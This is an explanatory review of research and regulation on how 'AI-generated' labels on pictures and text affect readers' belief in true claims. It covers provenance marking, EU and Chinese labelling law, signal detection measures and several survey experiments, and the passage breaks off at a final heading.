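# How "AI-generated" labels affect readers' belief in true claims

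## What does an AI label tell a reader, and how is belief measured?

An AI label is a visible notice that artificial intelligence generated or altered a picture or a text. Large social media platforms attach such labels to some posts, and the European Union and China now require them by law for much AI-generated content, mainly to protect people from deception. In an April 2025 online survey, reported in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed 24 posts to 1,354 people. One post correctly announced that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of the television series *Wednesday*, and included an AI-generated picture. Participants were more hesitant to believe true claims of this kind when the picture was labelled "AI-generated", although the label had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

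### Three judgements and four kinds of post

A reader of the Lady Gaga post can judge the picture's provenance (how it was made, and by whom or what), whether the scene it shows took place, and the veracity of the claim that Lady Gaga will appear in the series. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An AI picture may show an invented scene next to a true claim, or reconstruct a real event that nobody photographed. A genuine photograph of a real fire can illustrate a false story about who started it.

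An AI label only indicates how content was made, but people sometimes read more into it. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran five online focus groups with 18 people from the EU and the United States. One participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not". "Real" could refer to the picture, the scene or the story, but the label only indicates whether the picture is real.

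Crossing the origin of the picture with the veracity of the claim gives four kinds of post. The examples come from the survey.

| Kind of post | Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| human/true | There was an attempt to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | none |
| human/false | A previously unknown species has turned up in Chernobyl | none |
| AI/true | Lady Gaga will appear in season 2 of *Wednesday* | "AI-generated" |
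| AI/false | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham, England | "AI-generated" |

Even a perfect labelling system would give the Lady Gaga post and the Birmingham post the same notice. The notice is a process label, which describes how content was made, whereas a harm label warns that content may mislead.

### How a label gets onto a picture

Most platforms leave much of the labelling to users. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require people to declare realistic synthetic content that could mislead viewers, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe. Platforms usually label content from their own AI tools automatically. Self-disclosure fails when the uploader lies, forgets or cannot work the setting. One focus group participant had tried Instagram's option and could not tell whether it did anything. Even in China, where the law requires disclosure, regulators penalised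 13,421 accounts in a single campaign against unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026).

Signed metadata lets platforms label pictures without relying on the uploader's honesty. Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the software that makes a picture adds a cryptographically signed record of the tool, the author and the editing history to the file. A platform that supports the standard can read the record and add a label. But a screenshot produces a new file without the record, and platforms that do not support the standard may remove it. Some focus group participants were surprised at how little skill it takes to get rid of the record.

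A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it can survive when metadata does not. Google has developed one such watermark, SynthID, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships with other companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA. Coverage is limited because an image carries a watermark only if the generator's maker chose to build one in.

Detectors, which work without anyone's cooperation, are usually machine-learning models that search a picture for traces of the generation process. They have trouble with pictures from unfamiliar generators and with pictures altered to fool them, and they can mistake a photograph for an AI picture. Partial edits are a problem for every method. If a photographer cleans up a background with an AI tool and the platform labels any file with an AI entry in its history, a photograph of a real event is labeled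 "AI-generated". The focus groups could not agree on how much AI editing should lead to a label.

Mislabelling therefore includes both AI pictures without a label and human-made pictures with one. A few participants had not realised that human-made pictures could be labelled as AI.

### Legal duties in December 2026

In the European Union, the duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides them between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use the systems professionally. Providers must mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable form. For systems already on the market before 2 August, this marking duty began on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), which was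 revised after lawmakers amended the Act in July. The duty now covers both old and new systems.

Machine-readable marks are invisible to readers, so deployers have a separate duty to disclose "deep fakes" visibly or audibly. The Act defines these as AI-generated or AI-manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, things, places or events and that a person would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish between the two terms. Authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation, including whether an event really unfolded as shown, while truthfulness concerns whether it is factually correct.

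Because of the "or" in the definition, a photorealistic AI picture that passes for a photograph can fall under the duty even if every word beside it is correct and nobody meant to deceive. The required notice covers only the picture's artificial origin, so readers cannot tell from it whether the picture failed on authenticity, truthfulness or both. Some AI pictures fall outside the definition, such as a cartoon of a historical event or a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

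Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption does not cover pictures, so a newspaper that illustrates a carefully checked true story with a photorealistic AI image must label the image but need not label AI-drafted text in the story.

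Many AI pictures will still reach Europeans unlabelled. The Act does not cover private individuals who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional use and share them on social media. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers under the Act, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. No one has to go back and label content from before 2 August 2026. Fines for breaching the duties that do apply can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

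The law is accompanied by a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. One section covers how providers mark content, and another covers how deployers label it. Providers are asked to use several layers of marking, including signed metadata and imperceptible watermarks, because no single technique is enough at present, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI generated content*. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among those that accepted the section for providers. Deployers can also choose to use an EU icon, which has variants for fully generated and partly modified content. In the Commission's user tests, people recognised the basic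 icon better with text beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, reach further. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, whether or not the content could pass for authentic. Services that generate content must put implicit labels in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of service, add explicit labels that users can perceive. Anyone who publishes AI content on a platform has to declare it. Platforms must check uploads and label them as AI-generated if the metadata show it, as possibly AI-generated if the user declares it but the metadata do not confirm it, or as suspected AI-generated if there are other traces. These notices give readers some idea of how sure the platform is that the content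 is AI-generated, but not of whether its claims are true.

China has tightened enforcement during 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that regulators punished three platforms in April for labelling failures. In May the internet regulator told all platforms to require labelling before anyone can post a short video, and to tag existing videos, according to MLex (2026). A true AI-generated post by a private person is thus subject to a duty of disclosure in China but not in the EU.

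### How experiments measure belief

To measure a label's effect on belief, researchers randomly assign people to see the label or not, then compare the two groups. If people chose their own group, differences in age, politics or trust in the media could produce a gap in belief even if the label had no effect.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues assigned each participant to one of three groups, which all rated the same 24 posts, six of each kind. The control group saw no labels, and the labelling group saw a label on every AI picture. In the mislabelling group, two of the six posts of each kind were labelled incorrectly, with a label on a human-made picture or none on an AI picture. The team rotated these errors so that each post was mislabelled equally often.

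The posts were identical, so any difference between the control group and the labelling group has to come from the labels or the instructions, which differed slightly. Participants who would see labels learned that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated, while the control group learned only that some posts might contain AI images. All three groups also knew that their task was to identify posts with false claims, which probably made them more wary than they would be while scrolling through a feed. This is a reason to trust the differences between groups more than the absolute levels of belief.

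For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about the claim itself, such as "Is Lady Gaga going to appear in Wednesday Season 2?", and then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. If the question had been whether the post was "real", a participant who believed the news could still have answered no because of the picture.

Some experiments ask participants whether they believe a claim, yes or no, and researchers can report the label's effect in percentage points. If 70% believe a true claim without the label and 62% believe it with the label, the belief penalty is 8 percentage points. Other experiments use rating scales, for instance from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), and compare average ratings. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings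 spread. A drop of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is an effect of 0.2 SD, and so is a drop of 5 points on a hundred-point scale with an SD of 25. However, the same drop in points looks larger in SD when participants' ratings are closer together.

To tell whether a fall in belief means that people have become better judges, researchers need to separate discernment from response bias. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones, and response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the claim. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates them using two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of true claims that people call true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false claims that they call true.

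The theory assumes that every claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both sorts. The reader says "true" whenever plausibility exceeds some personal threshold. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in SD, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Two formulas follow:

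- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- response bias: c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two curves and measures discernment. When d′ = 0, the reader cannot tell true claims from false ones. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The reader leans towards answering "false" when c is positive and "true" when it is negative.

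Now take 100 AI/true posts and 100 AI/false posts, first without labels and then with them. The numbers are invented.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| H (true claims believed) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| FA (false claims believed) | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| z(H) | 0.496 | 0.000 |
| z(FA) | −0.496 | −0.994 |
| d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The labels lower belief in both true and false claims. Readers believe 15 fewer false claims but reject 19 more true ones, so total errors rise slightly, from 62 to 66. Their discernment, measured by d′, is unchanged, and they have only raised their threshold for believing a claim by half an SD. A simpler measure of discernment, H − FA, would fall from 0.38 to 0.34, so a study that used it might conclude that readers had become slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

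With only six posts of each kind, some participants will believe all six true claims, a proportion of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a "true" answer to the count and one post to the total, which turns 6 out of 6 into 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

In contrast to the example, a label that helps readers judge claims would leave H at 0.69 and lower only FA, to 0.16, raising sensitivity from 0.99 to 1.49. An experiment that used only AI/false posts would show the same fall in belief in both cases, from 31% to 16%, so researchers could not tell whether readers had become better at judging claims or just more doubtful overall. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues had this limitation, because all its pictures were AI-generated and misleading. Adding only human/true posts would not solve the problem, because a reader could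 get a perfect score without considering the claims, by calling every labelled post false and every other post true.

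## Do other experiments with labelled pictures find the same?

In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, a typical participant's chance of believing a true claim beside an AI picture fell from about 45% to about 37% when the picture was labelled. This belief penalty comes from a single survey, but other researchers have put AI labels on pictures in political posts, a news article, charity appeals and health advertisements. Some found lower belief or trust, and others found no change. However, they often asked about different things, such as the picture, the post, the news outlet or the sender.

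### Political posts and political images

The closest parallel is *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents in total. Respondents evaluated political news posts with pictures, some making true claims and some making false ones. Labels made AI-generated pictures seem less authentic, and also lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

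The size of the sample matters because labels usually have small effects. In two experiments that used only misleading AI pictures, Wittenberg and colleagues, in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels lowered belief by 0.21 and 0.25 SD and willingness to share by 0.15 and 0.11 SD. For two equal groups and one rating per person, a standard approximation gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group:

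n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in SD, and the two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD requires about 390 people per group, and detecting one of 0.1 SD requires about 1,570. Two experiments with 11,044 respondents in total can detect effects of this size. A study with 100 or 200 people per group will often miss them, so a null result from such a study is weak evidence that labels have no effect.

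Some of this drop may be distrust of the picture, since believing a post is slightly different from believing its claim. Distrust of the picture probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the claim alone and still found lower belief when the picture was labelled.

*The Unintended Consequences* also tested partial labelling, where only some AI pictures carry a label. Exposure to it made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, in which people take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. Partial labelling is normal on social media. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard provenance signals received a label. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified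 in the audit's samples. A label can therefore make people believe an AI/true post less, while an unlabelled AI/false post beside it seems more authentic. However, the reported gain is in authenticity, and people may find a picture authentic without believing the claim next to it.

*It Works When It Works* reports a different result. In the first of its two online experiments, participants judged the provenance and veracity of political images and how likely they were to engage with them. Labels reduced how much human involvement participants saw in the making of an image, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels did not affect perceived veracity or intended engagement, which fits the purpose of a process label, since it is meant only to tell people how an image was made.

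It is hard to say how far this contradicts the larger study, because *It Works When It Works* collected ratings of images, whereas the larger study asked about news posts with claims attached. A finding of no impact also does not rule out a small drop in ratings unless the margin of error is smaller than the 0.1 or 0.2 SD that other experiments have found.

The follow-up experiment in *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of the implied authenticity effect. Seeing labelled AI images had almost no total effect on how people judged later, unlabelled AI images. The analysis attributes this to two influences that cancelled out. Labels on some images made the unlabelled ones look more human-made, but they also made people more sceptical in general. This breakdown is less certain than the total effect, because the experiment could randomise who saw labels but not who became sceptical.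 If it is right, partial labelling could make unlabelled pictures seem more or less authentic, depending on which influence is stronger in a given audience.

### A labelled picture in a news article

*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) measured an outcome closer to behaviour. In the experiment, 2,870 UK adults read a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a reputable outlet led by academics. Each reader saw one of four versions. Two showed the original news agency photograph, with or without its credit line. The other two showed a closely matched copy made with the image generator DALL·E, with or without the label "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)".

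After reading, people decided whether to sign up for the outlet's weekly newsletter. They then answered the question "Based on the sample article you just saw, was the image AI-generated?", with yes and no as the only options, and rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality.

| Picture in the article | Said it was AI-generated | Signed up for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
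| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

None of the differences in sign-ups is statistically significant. Recognition of the AI picture was only 5.8 percentage points higher when it had a label, and almost half of the people who had seen the label still answered that the picture was not AI-generated. Many people were probably guessing, since random answers would produce about 50% in every row. Some of the 47.2% who called the uncredited photograph AI-generated may therefore not have suspected this while reading.

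Adena and colleagues argue that people react strongly to AI pictures, even though average sign-ups barely changed. People who believed the picture was AI-generated signed up less often, by about 10 percentage points, whether or not they were right. If this gap is causal, a label that changes the minds of 5.8% of readers would lower sign-ups by about 0.6 points (0.058 × 10), but the experiment could only rule out average effects larger than 5.5 to 7.8 points. It therefore shows that a small caption had little effect on sign-ups, but not what a label would do if everyone noticed it.

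These beliefs may not have caused the gap, though. The researchers assigned the pictures at random, but people formed their own beliefs about them and reported those beliefs after deciding whether to sign up for the newsletter. A reader who disliked the article or distrusted the outlet might both decline the newsletter and suspect the picture was AI. The paper also reports that AI pictures raised sign-ups among people who misjudged the picture's origin and lowered them among people who judged it correctly. This reversal follows from the same gap, because judging correctly means believing that an AI picture is AI and that a photograph is real.

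The random assignment gives firmer evidence about the outlet's reputation. On average, people who saw the labelled AI picture rated the outlet lower than people who saw the credited photograph. The researchers also ran an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses only the differences in recognition that come from random assignment. It linked recognition of the AI picture to lower ratings of the outlet, but was too imprecise to show whether recognition reduced sign-ups. The analysis assumes that the label affects ratings only by changing what people believe about the picture.

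Participants in this experiment were not asked whether the article's claims were true. At least one applied the label to the text too, writing "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated". A lower rating for an outlet's accuracy could reflect doubt about the article, but doesn't prove it.

### Would the message do better with no picture?

For an editor deciding whether to use an AI picture, the comparison with plain text matters as well as the belief penalty. In an invented example, 60% of readers believe a true claim on its own, 70% believe it with an unlabelled AI picture, and 62% believe it with a labelled one. The label lowers belief by 8 points, but belief is still 2 points higher than with plain text.

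Earlier research suggests that this could happen, because a picture affects how much people trust the information beside it. Grubbs (2025) started from this finding in a master's thesis at Mississippi State University, *The influence of incorrectly labelled AI-generated images on subjective feelings of truth*. In three experiments, Grubbs studied "truthiness", the feeling that a statement is true, and memory for statements shown beside images with an "AI-generated" warning. The title indicates that the labels were wrong, so the thesis also bears on mislabelling. The abstract gives no results, so it is not evidence for or against a penalty.

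*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (Bünzli and Eppler, 2026) included a text-only group in its third study. The 1,494 participants read a call for climate action either on its own, with a highly realistic AI picture of a disaster, or with the same picture labelled "created by artificial intelligence". Those who saw the unlabelled picture also said whether they thought it was a photograph, AI-generated or of uncertain origin.

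The label did not weaken the picture's emotional effect. Compared with text alone, the picture increased fear, sadness, guilt and despair by almost the same amount among people who took it for a photograph, people who suspected AI or were unsure, and people who read the label (coefficients of 1.07, 1.10 and 1.11). But the picture also lowered trust in the sender and provoked reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that occur when people feel pressured. Both effects were especially strong when people suspected AI or saw the label.

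The label went along with lower trust, but the clearest loss of support appeared among people who suspected AI without a label to confirm it. They were significantly less willing to accept personal sacrifices, such as higher petrol taxes. As in the newsletter experiment, these people had selected themselves and may have been more sceptical of the appeal from the start. The study also doesn't measure belief in a news claim, because the pictures showed disasters in fictitious cities and accompanied a request to act.

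### Charities and health campaigns

*Detection and Spill-Over Effects of AI-Generated Images in Political Messages* is closer to news, because it measured how credible people found a message as well as its source. In two experiments, 890 German-speaking participants saw posts by fictional NGOs with real photographs, AI pictures or labelled AI pictures. The participants in the first experiment, mostly young and highly educated, were good at spotting AI pictures. Those in the second, who were closer to the general population, struggled to spot them without a label and did significantly better with one. Among people far from the political centre, labels could also reduce the credibility of the message and its source. How much the picture looked like evidence of an event made no difference.

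If both experiments used all three kinds of picture, each group had about 150 people on average. By the formula above, an experiment with groups that small can reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 SD or more, which is larger than the drops in belief that Wittenberg and colleagues found. People near the political centre may therefore also apply a small penalty that the experiments missed.

Comments on real charity posts suggest that a label doesn't stop people from arguing about the picture. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) reports that a study of NGO posts found audiences became critical and looked for flaws, even though the organisations had properly disclosed 85% of the AI images. This evidence is observational, so it can't show whether people would have been more or less critical without the disclosures.

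A trial with health messages produced the clearest null result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* compared AI-generated anti-vaping advertisements, developed with young people, with existing ones from health agencies. Labels indicating the source had no significant association with any of five measures of perceived message effectiveness. Inattention probably does not explain this, because the result was similar among the 462 participants (75%) who passed a check that they had noticed the label. But people can find an advertisement effective without judging each factual claim in it, and warnings about vaping are familiar enough that a picture may add little to their credibility.

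The table compares the main experiments that could have found a penalty for true or otherwise legitimate content.

| Study | Participants | Labelled material | What people judged | Result of labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences* | 11,044 | Political news posts | Image authenticity, belief in post, sharing | All lower; belief and sharing fell even for true claims |
| *It Works When It Works* | Two online samples | Political images | Provenance, veracity, engagement | Only perceived provenance changed |
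| Adena and colleagues | 2,870 | One real news article | Newsletter sign-up, outlet quality | Sign-ups unchanged; outlet rated lower than with a credited photograph |
| Bünzli and Eppler (third study) | 1,494 | Climate appeal | Trust in sender, willingness to sacrifice | Lower trust; clearest fall in willingness came without a label |
| *Detection and Spill-Over Effects* | 890 | Posts by fictional NGOs | Credibility of message and source | Lower among people far from the political centre |
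| *Vaping Awareness Advertisements* | About 616 | Anti-vaping advertisements | Perceived effectiveness | No significant change |

### Why the results differ

Results vary similarly in research on labelled text. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of 47 studies, found mostly null or conditional effects on credibility, which varied with the topic, the form of the label, what people rated and the study design. The experiments with pictures differ in the same ways.

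The wording of the question probably matters most. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, labels lowered the credibility of the image by 0.34 SD, belief in the claim by 0.25 SD and willingness to share by 0.11 SD. The effect was smaller the less directly the question concerned the picture. The same people saw the same posts, so neither the sample nor the material can explain these differences. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether labels change how authentic images seem, which is different from whether people believe an accompanying claim. Studies can seem to contradict each other when they use words such as "credible" or "authentic" for different judgements.

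Political content is a weaker explanation, since the study with the clearest penalty for true posts and the study with no effect on veracity both used political material. A penalty also doesn't seem to require political content, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues found one across a set of true posts that included entertainment news. The audience's politics may matter more. If only people at the political margins rate labelled messages lower, as the NGO experiments suggest, the average penalty will depend on how many of them are in the sample.

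Readers also have their own suspicions about political pictures. In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, participants correctly identified 81.81% of AI-generated political images but only 64.14% of authentic ones, and they often misjudged authentic images that conflicted with their partisan views. A label adds less doubt when many people already doubt the picture. The stakes could have a similar influence outside politics, since *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people examined AI-generated images more sceptically when the content was high-stakes.

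Instructions affect whether people use a label. Participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey were looking for false claims, so they had a reason to treat any notice as a clue. Adena and colleagues didn't mention AI images before the article, because a warning would have made people scrutinise the picture. People spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, yet the label barely changed their answers about the picture's origin. Text labels can go unnoticed too. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* that, in a German experiment with nutrition advice, only about 42% of those who read the AI-labelled version said it had mentioned a source. Experiments that direct attention to whether claims are true may therefore overstate the penalty in an ordinary feed, while experiments with an easily missed caption may understate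 the effect on people who read it. But noticing a label doesn't always lead to a penalty, as the anti-vaping trial shows.

Behaviour has many causes besides belief. When Adena and colleagues asked people why they did or didn't want the newsletter, 47% of the answers fell under curiosity or novelty and only 1.8% mentioned trust or credibility, so a moderate loss of trust would hardly change sign-ups. The experiment could also have missed a small drop. With a sign-up rate of 37%, one SD is about 48 percentage points, so a fall of 0.11 SD, the smaller of Wittenberg and colleagues' two estimates for sharing, would be about 5 points. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), which tested different label designs, also found no significant change in reported engagement when labels were present, according to LeeYouk's summary. These results are compatible with a belief penalty, because people may believe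 a post slightly less and still click on it.

The gap between belief and behaviour does not explain why the two studies of political material differ, because *It Works When It Works* found no change in perceived veracity either. The most plausible remaining explanation is that participants judged posts with claims in one study and images in the other, although the second study may also have missed a small effect. Researchers could test these explanations by showing a large sample the same true posts with labelled pictures. They could ask some people about the picture and others about the claim, and tell only half of each group to look for falsehoods.

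## Is true text also believed less when it is labelled as AI-written?

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments, with 4,976 people in total, in which participants judged headlines with an AI label to be less accurate than headlines without one. The label lowered perceived accuracy about as much for true headlines as for false ones. Much of the research on how people respond to machine-written news, which dates back to at least 2014, measured whether an article seemed credible or well written rather than whether readers believed a particular claim.

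### Labelled headlines

In the first experiment, in late summer 2023, about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with a picture but no source. Half the stories were true and came from mainstream outlets, and the other half were false and came from fact-checking sites. Each story had two headlines, the original and one that ChatGPT wrote from the full article, and each participant saw only one of them. Half the participants rated how accurate the claim was, from 1 (certainly false) to 6 (certainly true). The rest rated how likely they were to share the post.

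Altay and Gilardi divided the participants into five groups. One saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI-written headline. A third group saw labels on half of the AI-written headlines, and a fourth saw them on half of the AI-written headlines and half of the human-written ones. The fifth group saw no AI labels but saw the label "false" on every false headline.

Correct AI labels lowered ratings by 0.17 points on the six-point scales, and perceived accuracy alone fell by 0.21 points. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, so the label reduced a true headline's perceived accuracy by roughly a sixth of that gap. The "false" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label. People evidently did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they became a little more suspicious.

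The label had a similar effect on headlines written by people, lowering ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points depending on the comparison group, so poor AI writing can't explain the penalty. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

Sharing intentions fell by 0.12 points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Altay and Gilardi suggest a floor effect, since most participants were already unlikely to share anything. This probably explains only part of the result, because the "false" label reduced sharing intentions by 0.52 points from the same low starting level.

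Labelling some headlines did not affect how readers responded to the unlabelled ones or how much they trusted the news. The implied authenticity effect found in some picture experiments did not appear here, at least not over a single session with 16 headlines.

### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

The second experiment, in March 2024, tried to find out where the penalty comes from. About 3,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom rated ten headlines each, for both sharing and accuracy. One group saw no labels and another saw labels without any explanation. Three more groups saw the same labels after reading a definition of "AI-generated":

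- weak: a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style
- medium: a journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft
- strong: AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article

Labels without a definition lowered ratings by 0.10 points compared with no labels, and labels with the strong definition lowered them by 0.08. Labels with the weak or medium definition had no significant effect. Because labels without a definition had much the same effect as those with the strong one, Altay and Gilardi conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise. Participants' answers support this. When asked what the label generally means, they agreed most with "AI wrote the whole article" (5.11 on a seven-point scale) and least with the idea that AI had selected the topic (3.29).

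However, the weak and medium definitions describe a smaller role for AI and also tell readers that a journalist was involved. The posts had no source, so this was the only sign that a professional stood behind the story. Readers may have been responding to the journalist's presence as much as to AI's smaller role. The strong definition combines choosing the topic with writing the text, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of AI doing each. The evidence is also weaker in the American half of the sample, where only the weak definition differed significantly from no definition.

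Still, given the main result, a general dislike of anything involving AI is an unlikely explanation. "AI aversion", psychologists' term for a tendency to rate content lower because it comes from AI, depended here on what people thought the AI had done.

### A policy article in a British sample

Altay and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel that people choose to join, and its members may know more about AI than most people. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a sample drawn at random from postal addresses in Great Britain. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The article looked like a BBC News page and included a picture. For about half the readers, the page ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report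 was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also lowered interest in learning more about basic income by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It barely changed support for the policy (−0.022, far from significant) or general concern about misinformation online. The drop in perceived accuracy did not depend on whether the article argued for basic income or presented both sides.

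A random half of the sample first read a short introduction to generative AI, which explained that news media had started to use it, and answered a question about how much they had heard of it. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the penalty larger, but it was 0.160 points smaller. Since the two halves were about equal in size, the penalty must have been roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. The team tentatively suggests that the introduction made AI in newsrooms seem more normal, so the label was less surprising. But this was one of about a dozen interactions the team tested, and it went against their prediction, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

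Unlike the definitions in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the introduction described generative AI in general and did not tell readers what AI had done for the article. If the result holds, the penalty comes partly from readers' unfamiliarity with generative AI, as well as from their assumption that the article was fully automated.

The experiment can show that a label makes ordinary policy coverage seem less accurate, but not whether readers would have doubted a false article more, because it didn't include one.

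### Why persuasion can survive a loss of perceived accuracy

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured persuasion directly. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message of about 100 words arguing for it. Few people hold firm views on the topics, which included salaries for college athletes and the import of medicines. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors by hand. They told some participants that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", told others that it came from a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about its author.

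The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The shift was 9.44 points with the AI label, 9.35 with no label and 10.73 with the human label, and none of these differences was significant. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI label, compared with no label, runs from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the messages' effect. Inattention does not explain the result, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed that AI had written the message.

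Perceived accuracy did not fall significantly either. An earlier version of the paper, by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), reports average ratings of 63.49 with the AI label, 63.86 with no label and 64.75 with the human label. Going by the standard errors, the AI label could have lowered ratings by up to about 2.7 points or raised them by up to about 2.0, compared with no label.

The experiments used different scales, so the table gives each result as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. These figures are slightly higher than Altay and Gilardi's own percentages, which correspond to dividing by the six answer options instead of the five steps between them.

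| Experiment | Labelled text | Compared with | Fall in perceived accuracy (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first | True and false headlines | No label | 4.2 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second | True and false headlines | No label | 2.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Policy article with picture | No label | 4.1 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy messages | No label | 0.4 (not significant) |

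A true fall of 2.4%, as in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, would be within the margin of error for the policy messages, but a fall of 4% would not. The word "expert" may have kept the penalty small by offsetting some of the distrust of AI, and Gallegos and colleagues say it may partly explain their null result. The messages' statistics and quotations from named specialists may also have kept the penalty small, because they let readers judge the argument on its merits, whereas readers mostly have to take a headline on trust.

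In the British experiment, perceived accuracy fell while support for the policy held steady. Support also depends on other things, such as people's views on work, taxes and fairness, which Wang and colleagues suggest are too stable for a single label to shift. Another possibility is that the article changed few minds to begin with, so the label had little persuasion to undo. The experiment can't test this because every participant read the article, leaving no one to compare them with.

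Even when a message persuades, a small drop in its perceived accuracy should have a very small effect on support. Suppose a message's persuasive effect is proportional to how accurate it seems. For the policy messages, a fall of 4.1 points from an accuracy rating of 63.86 is a loss of 6.4%, which would reduce a 9.35-point shift by 0.6 points. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,500 participants to detect a difference of 3 points. Detecting a difference one fifth as large would require 25 times as many people, or about 37,500. Labels could therefore lower perceived accuracy everywhere, and studies of persuasion would still mostly report no effect.

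This limits how far a newsroom can rely on the persuasion result. Someone can support salaries for college athletes while doubting a figure in the message. With a plain factual claim, such as the announcement that Lady Gaga will appear in *Wednesday*, readers have only the claim itself to believe or doubt, so the relevant measure is how accurate they think it is.

### Averages and counts of results

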